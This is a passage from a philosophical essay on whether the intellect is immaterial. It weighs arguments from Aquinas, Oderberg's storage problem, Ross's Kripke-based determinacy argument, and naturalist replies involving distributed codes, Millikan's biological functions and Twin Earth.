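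A more serious difficulty is that Klima needs to know what a material thing must represent, but the premise concerns only what a thing must be like to represent individuals. Even if every sense organ uses its spatial features to represent individuals, other material things may have spatial features that represent nothing. The definition in the textbook has a position on the page, but that position carries no information about where any triangle is. Klima deals with this by assuming that anything the mind derives naturally from the senses carries information about individuals if it has spatial and temporal features. He finds the assumption plausible, but it is very close to what he set out to prove.

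Some simple devices suggest that it is false. The water level in a rain gauge shows how much rain has fallen but not where each drop landed. The gauge has dimensions, and rain raises the level physically, not by convention. Klima could fairly reply that the level still depends on a particular shower in a particular garden, and that a gauge has no concept of rain. Something can lose details about individuals without coming to represent a universal. But Klima's argument requires that no material medium could lose all such details, and he has not shown that some must always remain.

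He is right that ink needs a reader to mean anything. A materialist who holds that a pattern in the girl's brain is about triangles has to explain how it can be, when nobody is in there reading it. But the same question would arise if the pattern were about a single triangle on a card, which Aquinas thought a bodily organ could represent. So the question is no special reason to think that the power that understands universals has no organ. Pasnau rejects both the argument from range and the argument from universality, but he has said he often feels that a persuasive version of the second is just beyond his grasp.

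Adam Wood's *Thomas Aquinas on the immateriality of the human intellect* (2020) assesses these arguments at book length. According to the book distributor Woodslane, Wood takes Aquinas's claim to be mainly about the way the intellect exists. He also restates it as the claim that no coordination between bodily parts, states and processes could explain what the intellect does.

This claim is more relevant to the brain, since nobody now supposes that a single uniform piece of tissue does a person's thinking, but it is also harder to establish. Aquinas's comparison with a vase of one colour doesn't show what billions of cells in constantly changing combinations can't do. Showing that no single part of the brain could have universal content wouldn't be enough either, because the parts might have it together. No single letter in the textbook's definition of a triangle applies to triangles, but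 the whole definition applies to all of them.

### The objection from brain injury

A blow to the head can stop someone from thinking, which seems odd if the intellect has no organ. Aquinas knew that injuries could do this, and he raises a version of the objection himself: people never understand anything without a phantasm, and phantasms need a body, so it seems that the intellect never acts apart from the body.

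Aquinas replies that the intellect needs the body to provide it with an object, not to serve as its organ. The phantasm is to the intellect what colour is to sight. If someone turns off the lights during a geometry lesson, the girl can no longer see the card, but her eyes are undamaged. In the same way, an injury to the organ of imagination or memory deprives the intellect of its object without damaging the intellect. In Klima's modern wording, the brain supplies highly processed sensory information and the intellect does the thinking.

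Aquinas explains mental tiredness similarly. Hard study tires people because it requires the sensory powers, which have organs, to prepare phantasms. He also thinks that the intellect and the senses respond differently to strong objects. A very bright light or a loud noise can damage a sense, but understanding something difficult makes easier things easier to understand afterwards. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the intellect has no organ. Practising a hard piece also makes easier pieces easier for a violinist, even though playing the violin depends on the fingers.

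The reply shows that brain injuries don't refute Aquinas, but they don't support him either, because we would expect the same effects if the brain did the thinking. His claim that the intellect depends on phantasms also makes it harder for him to show that the soul could think after death, when it would have no phantasms. He says that the soul will then understand in another way, as other substances without bodies do, but neither the range of the intellect nor its grasp of universals is evidence that the soul could do this.

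Researchers could separate the two explanations of brain injury if they found a patient who no longer understood what a triangle was, although all the bodily powers that supply phantasms of triangles were intact. If Aquinas is right, no injury could produce such a patient. But researchers would find it hard to be sure they had found one. For example, a woman with a head injury might still be able to picture triangles and pick them out from among squares, but no longer be able to follow the simplest proof about them. A follower of Aquinas could attribute this to damage to the cogitative power, which helps to prepare phantasms and does have an organ.

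## Oderberg's argument that concepts cannot be stored in the brain

David Oderberg, a present-day philosopher in the same tradition as Aquinas, argues from what a concept is rather than, as Aquinas did, from what the intellect can do. In the 2008 essay that supplied the example of "triangle" and "trilateral", he describes what he calls the storage problem. People store concepts in their minds, but he thinks a concept is the wrong kind of thing for a brain to store. If he is right, a better scanner would not help anyone find the girl's concept of a triangle, any more than it would help them find the number seven.

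Many dualists start from conscious experience instead. Oderberg is wary of this because he thinks even single-celled animals sense things, and he doesn't want an argument that implies that microbes have immaterial minds. He also accepts that people normally need their brains to think. In his view, the intellect needs the body to deliver information from the senses, much as a plant normally needs soil only to deliver nutrients and can grow in water that contains them. Like Aquinas, he therefore expects the girl's brain to be active while she does geometry.

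His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A concept is an entity, not an ability, a practice or a kind of behaviour.
2. The concepts that a person has are in her mind, because judging and reasoning work on what is in the mind.
3. Concepts are abstract, unextended and universal.
4. Brains and all other bodily things are concrete, extended and particular, and nothing of that sort can store something abstract, unextended and universal.
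5. So no bodily thing stores concepts.
6. Therefore the mind is not wholly material.

The fourth premise needs some care, because triangularity is in the teacher's white card, which is concrete, extended and particular. Oderberg accepts that the card has triangularity by being triangular. When the girl acquires the concept, nothing in her brain becomes triangular, yet he holds that she now has triangularity in her mind. He asks how matter could hold a universal without being an instance of it.

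### Whether a concept is an ability

Kenny would reject the argument's first premise, since he thinks the girl's concept is an ability. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), he says that an ability has no length, breadth or location. A mechanic who takes a car apart won't find its ability to slow down among its parts, but nobody concludes from this that the car is partly immaterial.

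Kenny says much the same about memory. Recording a song on a tape changes the tape, but the change is not a memory, and the tape doesn't remember anything when it plays. On this view, the girl's geometry lessons left something in her brain that she needs in order to have the concept of a triangle, but it isn't the concept itself. Wittgenstein went further and suggested that some mental abilities might have no physical vehicle at all. Kenny admits that he can't reconcile this with his understanding of causality.

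In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker also treat having a concept as mastery of the use of an expression. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends much of this approach. He argues that properties and states have no location, so people should ask only where mental processes and activities take place. But he thinks the approach's supporters go too far when they deny that the brain is the organ of cognition. One can therefore agree with Oderberg that a concept has no place in the brain and still disagree with Aquinas about whether thinking has an organ.

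Oderberg replies that abilities presuppose concepts. To sort triangles from other figures, he argues, the girl must already recognise corners and be able to think of a figure as having them. Her ability to draw conclusions about triangles must also be based on something, which he thinks can only be what she already understands through having the concept. He treats the ability to give a definition in the same way. He rejects Jerry Fodor's objection that most concepts have no definitions, since chemists can define gold by its atomic number, but he thinks that an ability to define things would still need explaining. In his view, the girl must have gained all these abilities from an operation she once performed with her intellect.

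The toy box with a triangular hole sorts shapes without any such understanding, but it also has no concept of a triangle, so someone who holds that concepts are abilities needs to choose richer abilities. These can distinguish some concepts that apply to exactly the same things. A flat triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. A boy with a ruler could pick out the triangles with equal sides, and a boy with a protractor those with equal angles, and neither would know that they had picked the same triangles until somebody proved it to them. Oderberg allows that such cases are more plausible with complicated figures than with "triangle" and "trilateral", where any child who notices the corners will also notice the sides.

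Oderberg's demand for something prior is less persuasive. A child learns to ride a bicycle by practising, which changes her brain and muscles. She doesn't first acquire an item called "riding" that gives her the ability. Kenny could say that the girl learned about triangles in a similar way, and that understanding sentences about triangles is part of the ability, not its source. Her concept can't consist in a past operation either, because even if she forgets all her geometry by the age of ninety, it will still be true that she performed the operation when she was nine. For her to have the concept now, something must have lasted since her lessons, and that could be a vehicle in her brain.

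McGinn, who is not a Thomist, also denies that having a concept is a skill. He says people can get better at thinking but not at having a concept, which is more like a state. Oderberg can't use this argument, because he says that for most concepts, having them seems to be a matter of degree. An expert on fish, for example, grasps the concept of a fish more fully than he does.

More recent defenders of the view that concepts are abilities have tried to say which abilities are needed. Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, imagines a woman who chats about tomtits, praising their black heads and yellow breasts, but thinks they are mammals. Bulov concludes that being able to use a word in conversation is not enough for having the concept. On this account, having the concept of a dog includes being able to tell dogs from other things, combine an image of a dog with other images, and see how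 dogs relate to puppies and hounds. It also requires a higher ability that coordinates the rest. Bulov's evidence is that people respond to a word faster and more accurately after seeing a picture of the same thing or of something in the same category, which suggests that the abilities belonging to one concept are linked. But links between stored representations would produce the same effect.

This approach also has trouble explaining how concepts combine. A man who can juggle and ride a unicycle may be unable to juggle on a unicycle, but a girl who can think of black things and of dogs can immediately think of a black dog, and can see that the new concept comes from the other two. Oderberg argued in 2005 that people who refuse to treat concepts as things can't explain this. The ability to recognize things, in particular, doesn't combine so neatly. According to the Open Encyclopedia's entry,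 people's typical pet is something like a dog or a cat and their typical fish is something like a trout, but their typical pet fish is something like a goldfish. Bulov includes the ability to combine words and images in the concept of a dog, but this names the ability without explaining it.

Oderberg's first premise is somewhat plausible, because thoughts do seem to have parts that people reuse. But this does little to show that the mind is immaterial, since most philosophers and scientists who believe in such parts think they are in the brain.

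### Tokens, types and grasping

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who take concepts to be mental representations argue that this view explains how people can have an unlimited variety of thoughts, and how thinking can be both rational and carried out by a brain. They agree with Oderberg that concepts are entities in the mind, but they say the brain has to hold only tokens of concepts, which are as concrete as words on a page.

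We say that a library with a copy of *Middlemarch* has the novel, and also that the novel is an abstract object, but it doesn't follow that part of the library is immaterial. A representationalist thinks Oderberg makes a similar mistake. On this view, the girl has the concept of a triangle in her mind because she has a token of it there, and the concept is abstract because it is a type that her teacher can share.

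Oderberg answers that grasping a concept can't be the same as having a token of a type in one's head. Pains also belong to types, and two people can have the same pain in the sense of having pains of the same type. Things in the world cause pains, just as dogs cause people to form the concept of a dog. Yet nobody grasps a pain in the way that they grasp a concept.

Oderberg is right that it can't be a complete account, but a representationalist doesn't need to claim that it is. Unlike a pain, the girl's concept is about triangles, and she can use it to reason about them. If these differences explain why people speak of grasping concepts but not pains, what she has in her head could still be a token. Representationalists still have to explain how a token comes to be about triangles.

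Oderberg holds that the universal itself enters the girl's mind. He thinks that any other view puts something between her and the world. If she had only a symbol for triangles, or a Fregean sense, she would be in touch with that, and only indirectly with what triangles have in common. He also argues that people judge and reason about things outside their minds by working on things in their minds, so the universal must be in the mind if they are to reason about it directly.

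A representationalist can reply by borrowing Aquinas's distinction between what the girl thinks with and what she thinks about. She thinks about triangles by means of a token in her brain, which she doesn't have to inspect first. Reasoning about something also doesn't require it to be in the mind. A historian can reason about the battle of Waterloo without having a battle in her head, and it isn't obvious why triangularity should be different.

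The storage problem arises only if the universal itself is in the mind. If the girl has only something that represents triangularity, then anyone who infers that what she has in her mind is universal because what she thinks about is universal commits the content fallacy of which Pasnau accused Aquinas.

Oderberg's treatment of sensation shows how much his argument depends on the assumption. He doesn't think animals need immaterial minds to feel pain, because a dog in pain has only a particular pain, caused in the usual way, and a particular pain may well have a place in the nervous system. The concept of pain is different, he says, because to acquire it a person has to abstract what all pains have in common and take that into her mind. A representationalist would explain the concept in the same way that Oderberg explains the pain. The dog has a token of pain, and its owner also has a token,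 but of something that represents pain.

It is also unclear whether having the universal in her mind would help the girl understand it. Kenny criticises those who explain recognising a friend by saying that the mind consults a picture of the friend. The mind would then have to recognise the picture, and that recognition would also need explaining. Likewise, if triangularity entered the girl's mind, we would still have to explain how she understands it. Oderberg says that she lays hold of it directly, but this describes understanding without explaining how it happens. The same objection applies to anyone who thinks that she understands triangles by reading a symbol in her brain.

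### Concepts that have no parts

Oderberg raises a further problem for the view that the brain could store at least some concepts. Suppose a brain stored "black" in one place and "dog" in another, and stored "black dog" by connecting the two. He asks where it could store a concept that doesn't break down into others, such as being, unity, identity and perhaps good. Such a concept has no parts, so he thinks only a place with no parts could hold it. But any region of the brain has a left half and a right half, and he thinks a point with no size is nothing at all.

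Oderberg thinks materialists would face a difficulty even if there were places without parts. If a single point held all the simple concepts, it would be hard to understand how they could all be there. If each concept had its own point, a materialist would have to explain how one mind has them all.

Oderberg considers the objection that a law of nature might prevent any region below a certain size from holding a concept. No part of the smallest region that could hold one would then hold a concept, just as no part of a simple concept is a concept. He replies that the region would still have parts, whereas a simple concept has none of any kind.

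But there is no reason a store must be built like what it stores. The word "one" has three letters, and none of them means a third of one. Philosophers call the concept of unity simple because nobody can analyse it into other concepts, which doesn't imply that whatever carries it must be indivisible. A pattern across a thousand cells could carry it as long as no smaller group of those cells carried part of its meaning. A region of the smallest possible size would meet this condition, and Oderberg rejects it only because he expects the concept and the region to match in every respect.

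Oderberg also faces the difficulty about unity, because it is no easier to see how different concepts could be together in a mind without parts than at a point.

### The argument from size

Oderberg also asks how much space complex concepts would take up in the brain. If more complex concepts take up more space, he argues, people should eventually run out, because a concept can always be more complex. If they take up less, then the concept of a black, furry, friendly, small, loyal, hungry dog fits into a smaller region than the concept of a dog, and he doesn't see how less tissue could store more.

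These aren't the only possibilities, since concepts could take up the same amount of room and share it. Imagine 100 units, each of which can be active or inactive. If every unit stands for one concept, the system can represent 100 concepts. Suppose instead that it uses a distributed code, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of exactly five active units. There are 100 ways to choose the first unit, 99 ways to choose the second, and so on. Because the order of the five doesn't matter, we divide by the 120 orders in which someone could choose them:

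(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

Each pattern has five active units, whether it stands for a dog or for something much more complicated. Each unit belongs to 3,764,376 patterns, so asking which concept it stores is like asking which English word the letter "e" stores. Adding one unit would provide nearly four million new patterns.

A real system could not use all of these patterns, because each has 475 close neighbours that differ from it only by having one active unit swapped for another, and a cell that misfired could easily turn one into the other. To avoid such errors, the system could number its units from 0 to 99 and use only patterns whose five numbers add up to a total with the same last two digits, such as 00. This would leave about 750,000 patterns, no two of them close neighbours, because swapping one unit for another always changes those digits.

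The patterns would also interfere with one another. Suppose that the girl thinks of a dog and a man at the same time, and that the two patterns share no units. The ten active units contain 252 different groups of five. Even someone who knew which two concepts were involved couldn't tell whether the dog was chasing the man or the man was chasing the dog. The system would need some way to keep the parts of a thought separate and in order. For example, it could activate the patterns one at a time, the way people say words. With sequences of just two patterns, the same 100 units could represent over five quadrillion combinations. Her thought of a black, furry, friendly, small, loyal, hungry dog would then take longer than her thought of a dog, but it wouldn't need its own region or a larger one.

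This gives us a way out of Oderberg's dilemma about size, but it doesn't show that 100 units could remember 75 million concepts, because the calculation only counts the patterns that the units can display. The girl also has to keep her concepts while she is asleep. Her brain might do this through connections that restore the right pattern when she needs it. But 100 units form only 4,950 pairs, far too few to restore any of 75 million unrelated patterns on demand. A brain has vastly more cells and connections, but storing a concept would still use up some of its capacity.

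Oderberg also argues that there is no limit to the concepts people can grasp, whereas no bodily organ can hold a potential infinity of anything. An eye, for example, takes in only colours and similar features, and not even all colours. But he admits that memory limits what people can retain. People do seem able to combine the concepts they have in unlimited ways, but a short list of rules is enough for that. Anyone who understands "mother of" can go on to the mother of the mother of Socrates, and so on until they lose count. This is why supporters of mental representations cite the unlimited variety of thought, which Oderberg uses against them, as evidence for their view.

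Counting patterns does not answer Oderberg's main argument, which would be the same even if the brain had unlimited room. Each activation of five units is still a particular event in a particular place. And in the example, we chose which pattern would stand for which concept. Nothing about five active units makes them stand for dogs rather than cats, or for anything at all.

### The exchange with Ramos-Díaz

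Objections to the storage problem have also come from within Thomism. Ramos-Díaz (2016), in *How Not to Argue against Materialism*, offers two readings of it. He argues that the stronger reading leads to absurdity and contradicts Oderberg's own Thomism. On the weaker reading, he thinks Oderberg has no adequate grounds for accepting the argument, and that the grounds Oderberg does offer seem to be in tension with Thomism. As the title shows, his objection is to a way of arguing against materialism. In 2024 he gave a lecture, *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*, at the Angelicum, a Catholic university in Rome, on a different argument for immateriality associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and James Ross.

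In *The Storage Problem Revisited*, Oderberg (2018) replied that he had never held the stronger version and that it misinterprets him, especially on the meaning of "concrete". He finds the weaker version closer to what he means, but says that the way Ramos-Díaz spells it out commits him to claims he rejects. He still thinks that getting concepts into a purely material intellect is like fitting a square peg into a round hole.

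The meaning of "concrete" matters to the argument. Philosophers often use the word for anything that exists as an individual and can act or change, unlike a number. In that sense the girl's intellect is concrete even if it is immaterial, and it is particular, since it is hers and not her teacher's. If nothing concrete and particular can store a concept, then an immaterial intellect can't store one either, and nobody has any concepts. Aquinas avoids this difficulty, since he allows an individual intellect to have universal thoughts. But if "concrete" just means "material", the fourth premise means that nothing material can store a concept, and a materialist would want a reason for that.

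Oderberg could instead argue that a concept might fit an immaterial mind better than a brain, because concepts and immaterial minds don't take up space and brains do. But the comparison with pegs and holes only works if storing a concept means putting one thing inside another. An immaterial mind has no inside, so the girl's concept can't be in it as a peg is in a hole. "In" must mean something else, and Oderberg would have to show that nothing that takes up space could have a concept "in" it in that sense.

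Oderberg says he doesn't have to explain how an immaterial mind holds concepts, only to show that matter isn't enough. He compares his position to negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not. His approach is fair if his reasons for ruling out matter don't also rule out everything else, but nobody can tell whether they do until someone explains what storing a concept involves.

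## Whether physical facts settle which concept a thought contains

Nobody assigns meanings to the patterns in the girl's brain, as we did with the imaginary code of 100 units, so if one of them is about triangles, something else must make it so. The American philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that nothing physical could. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

1. Some thinking is determinate. Someone who adds, for example, is definitely adding and not doing something incompatible with adding.
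2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

A thought is "determinate," in the sense used here, if there is a fact about which of several possible forms or contents it has. This sense is unrelated to whether causes fix their effects. Ross believed that all thinking is determinate, but he concentrated on logic and arithmetic, where he found the point easiest to prove. Like Aquinas, he allowed that thinking might need a physical medium, such as speech.

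### Plus and quus

Ross took much of his support for the second premise from a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Suppose the girl has never added a number as large as 57. Her teacher asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that what she has always meant by "plus" is a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

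x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 4 for 2 and 2, 55 for 52 and 3, and 112 for 56 and 56. Every sum in her exercise book is therefore also correct as "quaddition". If she has meant quus all along, the right answer to her teacher's question is 5, and by saying 125 she has changed her rule without noticing.

The suggestion is absurd but hard for her to refute. If she says that she meant plus, the sceptic asks what she meant by "plus". If she explains that adding two piles of marbles means counting them together, he asks whether by "counting" she has always meant a procedure that changes once a pile reaches 57. Practising with larger numbers won't help for long, because everybody has added only finitely many numbers, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only beyond the largest of them.

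The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what the girl meant. According to the reply Kripke took most seriously, this conclusion is correct, and people say that she means plus because her answers agree with those of the people around her.

Ross accepted the sceptic's reasoning for physical things but not for people. He argued that an adding machine's behaviour fits addition, but also fits a function that matches addition for 10^40 years and then gives answers that are one too large. No machine will last long enough to show the difference. Ross concluded that the machine only simulates adding.

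Ross thought that people really do add, and that anyone who denies it refutes himself. To say that people only imitate addition, the denier has to know what they are imitating, which requires a thought about addition rather than quaddition. And if nobody's reasoning has a definite form, then nobody reasons validly, including the denier. This is a good reply to a sceptic who thinks that nobody means anything in particular. It doesn't work against someone who thinks that people add with their brains, because that person accepts Ross's first premise and rejects the second.

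Kripke's puzzle seems to threaten Ross too, since it applies to what goes on in people's minds as well as to machines. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends Ross using the Thomist distinction between images and understanding. A mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides looks just like a picture of a circle, but someone thinking about that figure isn't thinking about a circle. Since Thomists already count mental pictures as bodily, Feser can agree with Kripke that pictures don't fix what anyone means and still hold that the intellect does.

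### From an incomplete record to no fact at all

Nobody disputes that any finite set of answers fits many functions. Ross needs the much stronger claim that there is no fact about which function a physical thing carries out, and his critics have focused on whether the first claim supports the second.

The physicist Robert Oerter (2013), in *Against Physicalism*, discusses one of Ross's examples, a curve drawn through a few points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points, so someone who has only the points can't tell which curve they came from, but it doesn't follow that they came from no curve. The philosopher Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, had already accused Ross of mistaking ignorance for indeterminacy. Feser replies that Kripke and Ross were both claiming more than a limit on what we can know. According to Kripke, even an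 all-knowing God could not find a fact that made someone mean plus rather than quus.

That depends on where God looks. The girl's past answers would not help him, but a calculator's working parts could. Suppose a calculator adds 68 and 57 in columns, as schoolchildren do. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, puts down 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which makes 125. The same few parts handle every column. A machine that followed quus would need an extra part to check whether either number had reached 57, so someone who opened both machines could tell them apart before anyone had typed in a number of 57 or more. This case contradicts Ross's view that not even the most minute description of a mechanism would help.

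A calculator's parts don't fully settle which function it computes, because every calculator has limits. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses this fact to build a new version of the argument. He imagines a wire that passes on as many electrical pulses as it receives, up to ten. If more than ten go in, nothing comes out. One engineer might say that the wire computes the identity function, which gives back every number unchanged, and that it fails above ten. Another might say that it computes "quidentity", which gives back numbers up to ten unchanged and turns larger ones into 0, and that it does so perfectly. The engineers agree about every pulse. The first can't settle the disagreement by saying that the wire would compute identity if it kept working normally, because she has to know what it is supposed to compute before she can say what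 counts as normal.

This version is harder to answer than Ross's because it concerns mistakes. If the girl is tired and says that 68 plus 57 is 115, she has added badly rather than correctly followed some other rule that gives 115. A physicalist has to explain what makes her answer wrong, and describing in more detail how her brain produced it won't be enough. Ramos-Díaz thinks that only the intentions of designers or users can set the standard of correctness for a machine, and that no physical facts could set it for a person.

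Dillard had also pointed out that there are definite differences between kinds of logic gate, the small circuits from which engineers build computers. An AND gate gives "true" only if both its inputs are true, whereas an OR gate needs only one. Feser answers that a circuit that behaves like one kind might be a faulty specimen of another, depending on what its designer intended. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate that is ambiguous even when it works properly. It gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high, so it is an AND gate if high voltage stands for "true" and an OR gate if high voltage stands for "false". They think many groups of neurons are ambiguous in the same way.

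This helps Ross less than it might seem, because the two descriptions of the gate predict the same voltage every time, whereas plus and quus can give different answers to the same question. Fresco and colleagues also think researchers can sometimes choose between descriptions by studying neighbouring structures.

### Dillard's rejoinder

Dillard (2014), in *Ross revisited*, supports the charge about ignorance with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes. Dillard defines "schmitosis" as a process that matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. Everything cells have done so far fits both descriptions, but nobody infers that cells don't undergo mitosis, or that mitosis is immaterial.

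Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that mitosis has no meaning, and that Ross's argument is about what thoughts mean. The difference is real, but Feser gives up part of what Ross claimed. Ross applied his reasoning to every physical process, including the fall of a stone. He also denied that adding machines add, whereas Feser says that a calculator does add because of the intentions of its makers and users. Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say?*, points out that Ross's text rules out this view.

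Oerter also complained that Ross's reasoning would apply equally to Hilda, an imaginary woman who can add. Feser answers that it would apply only if Hilda were purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Feser is right about the logic, but Ross then needs a reason other than Hilda's answers to think she adds, since her answers, like a machine's, fit quus as well as they fit addition. Ross's reason is that nobody can coherently deny that people add.

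Dillard suggests that a naturalist could do without determinate meanings. On a view he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, the girl counts as meaning plus as long as her answers don't provoke blank stares. Feser objects that people often nod at bad arguments. For example, many would accept that if rain makes the streets wet, and the streets are wet, it must be raining. People also stare at good arguments when the premises are odd, and nods and stares need interpreting as much as words do. Dillard's last objection is that if thoughts are immaterial, and people observe only one another's bodies, nobody can know what anyone else is thinking. Feser replies that materialists have the same problem, and that Dillard has it too if he thinks physical facts fix meanings that nobody could discover from those facts.

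Ross and Feser still have to explain how an immaterial thought can be about addition. Feser says that such a thought has no nature apart from its meaning. A word is also ink or sound and could have meant something else, but a thought of addition couldn't have been about anything else. Kripke considered a similar answer and called it desperate. Feser argues that some signs must have their meaning in themselves, because otherwise each sign would get its meaning from another without end. Even if he is right, he has only described what a thought must be like for the sceptic's argument not to apply to it. He hasn't explained how the girl came to have such a thought about plus. A physicalist who said that certain brain states simply are about addition would explain no less.

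### Causes, functions and natural properties

Most naturalists want to explain more than that. On the simplest causal theory, a pattern in the girl's brain is about triangles if triangles cause it. Suppose that in dim light she mistakes a slice of pizza for a triangle. The slice has caused the pattern too, so the theory implies that the pattern is about triangles or pizza slices, and that she has made no mistake. Some causal theorists avoid this result by counting only the causes at work while she was learning the concept. Jerry Fodor proposed instead that pizza slices cause the pattern only because triangles do, whereas triangles would still cause it even if pizza slices didn't.

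Feser, following Haldane, objects that causes can't distinguish the concept "triangle" from "trilateral", since the same figures would cause both. A causal theorist can answer that the two concepts have different parts. The girl has seen many angles and sides outside triangles, and experience could link one pattern in her brain to angles and another to sides. She could then combine either with a pattern for three. Arithmetic is harder for causal theories to explain, since the number 57 doesn't cause anything.

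Millikan (1990), in *Truth, Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, agrees that a naturalist must answer Kripke, and looks for the answer in biology. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though no person designed it to pump. This counts as failure because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Something can therefore have a standard to meet that nobody set.

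Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which catches females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across its eye. Every chase so far also fits countless odd rules that differ from this one only at some speed no male has met. But earlier males caught females, and so had offspring, because their turns suited the geometry of the chase, and the odd exceptions played no part in that success. A male that broke the original rule at a speed no hoverfly had met would therefore be making a mistake. Addition needs a further step, since nobody's ancestors had more children because they could add 68 and 57. On Millikan's account, evolution gave people general ways of learning, and these produce new purposes from the examples a person learns from.

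Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed related theories. Neander holds that if a sensory system evolved to produce a perceptual state in response to something, the state represents that thing. Shea holds that a system's internal states represent what they have to keep track of for the system to succeed at a task. The task counts only if evolution, learning or something similar has kept the system doing it because of the results. On his theory, the girl's own lessons can therefore fix what her brain states are about, without any appeal to her ancestors.

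A follower of Kripke will ask why the ordinary rule explains the hoverflies' success and the odd one doesn't, when both fit every successful chase. David Lewis had offered an answer in 1983. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike, and that, other things being equal, people's thoughts are about the more natural of the candidates. Green things, for example, are more alike than things that are green until midnight and blue afterwards. Quadding, unlike adding, means doing something different when the numbers get large, and nothing about the girl suggests that she intended to do that.

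People can still think about quus, as Kripke's readers do, but only after learning a definition or something like it. Some philosophers find it hard to believe that similarities in the world could help determine what a person means, whether or not she knows about them. Aquinas might have found this easier to believe, since he thought triangles shared a nature before anyone thought about them.

### The frog and the pellet

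A frog shoots out its tongue at a passing fly, and also at a small black pellet that an experimenter moves past it. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. When these cells set off a strike, the frog's brain might be representing a fly, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. The frog is wrong about the pellet if its brain represents a fly or food, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, the frog is right, even though it wasted its effort.

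A simple causal theory supports "small, dark and moving", because pellets set off the strike as well as flies do. Millikan's theory supports "food". Striking helped earlier frogs survive only when what they caught was nourishing, so food must be present for the strike to do its job in the usual way. Neander chose "small, dark and moving", because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to those features, and biologists explain how frogs find prey by describing how they detect these features. Fodor thought evolution couldn't settle the matter, because the small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved were mostly flies, and flies were food, so frogs usually caught all three together. Lewis's proposal is not much help either. Being a fly is arguably the most natural of the three properties, but the frog shows no sign of treating flies differently from beetles.

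Feser cites a similar example from Hilary Putnam. A dog is as satisfied with a vegetable substitute that looks, smells and tastes like meat as it is with real meat, so Putnam saw no reason to say that anything in the dog's brain corresponds to meat in particular. Feser concludes that brains shaped by evolution could give an animal successful behaviour but not concepts.

The frog's case may be unclear only because the frog can do little with its state besides strike with its tongue. A woman can think that something is a fly but not food, or that it is small and dark but not a fly, and she will act differently in each case. The same cells in her eye might respond to flies, food and small dark things, but activity further along in her brain would differ. So even if there is no fact about which of these the frog represents, there could still be a fact about what she is thinking. A researcher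 who finds a cell that fires at flies should still be cautious about calling it a fly cell.

### Twin Earth

Theories based on causes and theories based on biological functions both imply that facts outside the skull help to fix what a brain state is about. In the 1970s, Putnam argued for a similar conclusion about words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and wells is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists could have told H2O and XYZ apart, a man on Earth called Oscar says that water is good to drink. On Twin Earth, a man who matches him cell for cell says the same. (Human bodies contain water, so the two men couldn't match exactly, but the argument would work as well with a substance that people don't contain.) Putnam held that Oscar is talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ. If so, nothing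 in their heads explains why they are talking about different things.

Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts in 1979, with the man who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles. If the man's community had used "arthritis" for pains in the muscles as well as in the joints, his belief would have been true, and it wouldn't have been about arthritis, even with nothing different in his body. The same could apply to the girl. In another country, "triangle" might apply to any figure with three corners, even if its sides are curved, and a girl there might have met only straight-sided ones. Both girls have seen the same cards and heard the same words, and both would accept correction from their teachers. If Burge is right, they have different concepts, even if their brains match.

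Ross used a similar example in a later chapter also called *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. An American and a Spaniard each type "This is not a holiday". Their computers are in the same state, but the two people have different lists of public holidays in mind. Ross used this as an analogy for his view that differences between brain states can't match the differences between judgements. But laws and customs determine which days are holidays, and a physicalist can include those laws and customs among the physical facts.

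Feser reports that Brian Leftow suggested to Ross that information missing from the brain might be present in the brain and its surroundings together. Feser answers that including the surroundings only makes a bigger machine, and that nothing physical settles whether its next output is an addition or a malfunction. But if evolution or learning can make an output a mistake, the bigger machine does contain physical facts that settle this.

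This is a problem for anyone trying to locate concepts in the brain. A neuroscientist with a complete scan of Oscar's brain might find the vehicle of his thought, but she couldn't tell from the scan whether the thought contained a concept of water or of XYZ. She would also need to know which of the two liquids was in his environment.

Oscar's concept of water could still be a state of his brain, even though it is a concept of water only because of where he has lived. A genuine banknote may differ from a perfect forgery only in where it was printed, but it is still in somebody's wallet. Some philosophers deny that Oscar and his twin have different concepts. In their view, both men have the concept of a clear, drinkable liquid that fills the local rivers, and it applies to different stuff on each planet. Even if they are right, the neuroscientist would need some way to tell that the pattern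 in the scan was about a drinkable liquid.

In practice, neuroscientists also rely on facts outside the brain. An experimenter calls a cell a triangle cell because she knows what was on the screen when it fired. If all the three-cornered figures she showed had straight sides, her recordings fit both girls' concepts.

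## How a physical system might abstract

Even if something determines what a pattern in the girl's brain is about, she still has to get from the few triangles she has seen to a thought that covers all triangles. Aquinas attributed this step to the agent intellect. The British empiricists, who held that ideas come from experience, tried to explain it without such a power and ran into difficulties that any account of abstraction in the brain has to face.

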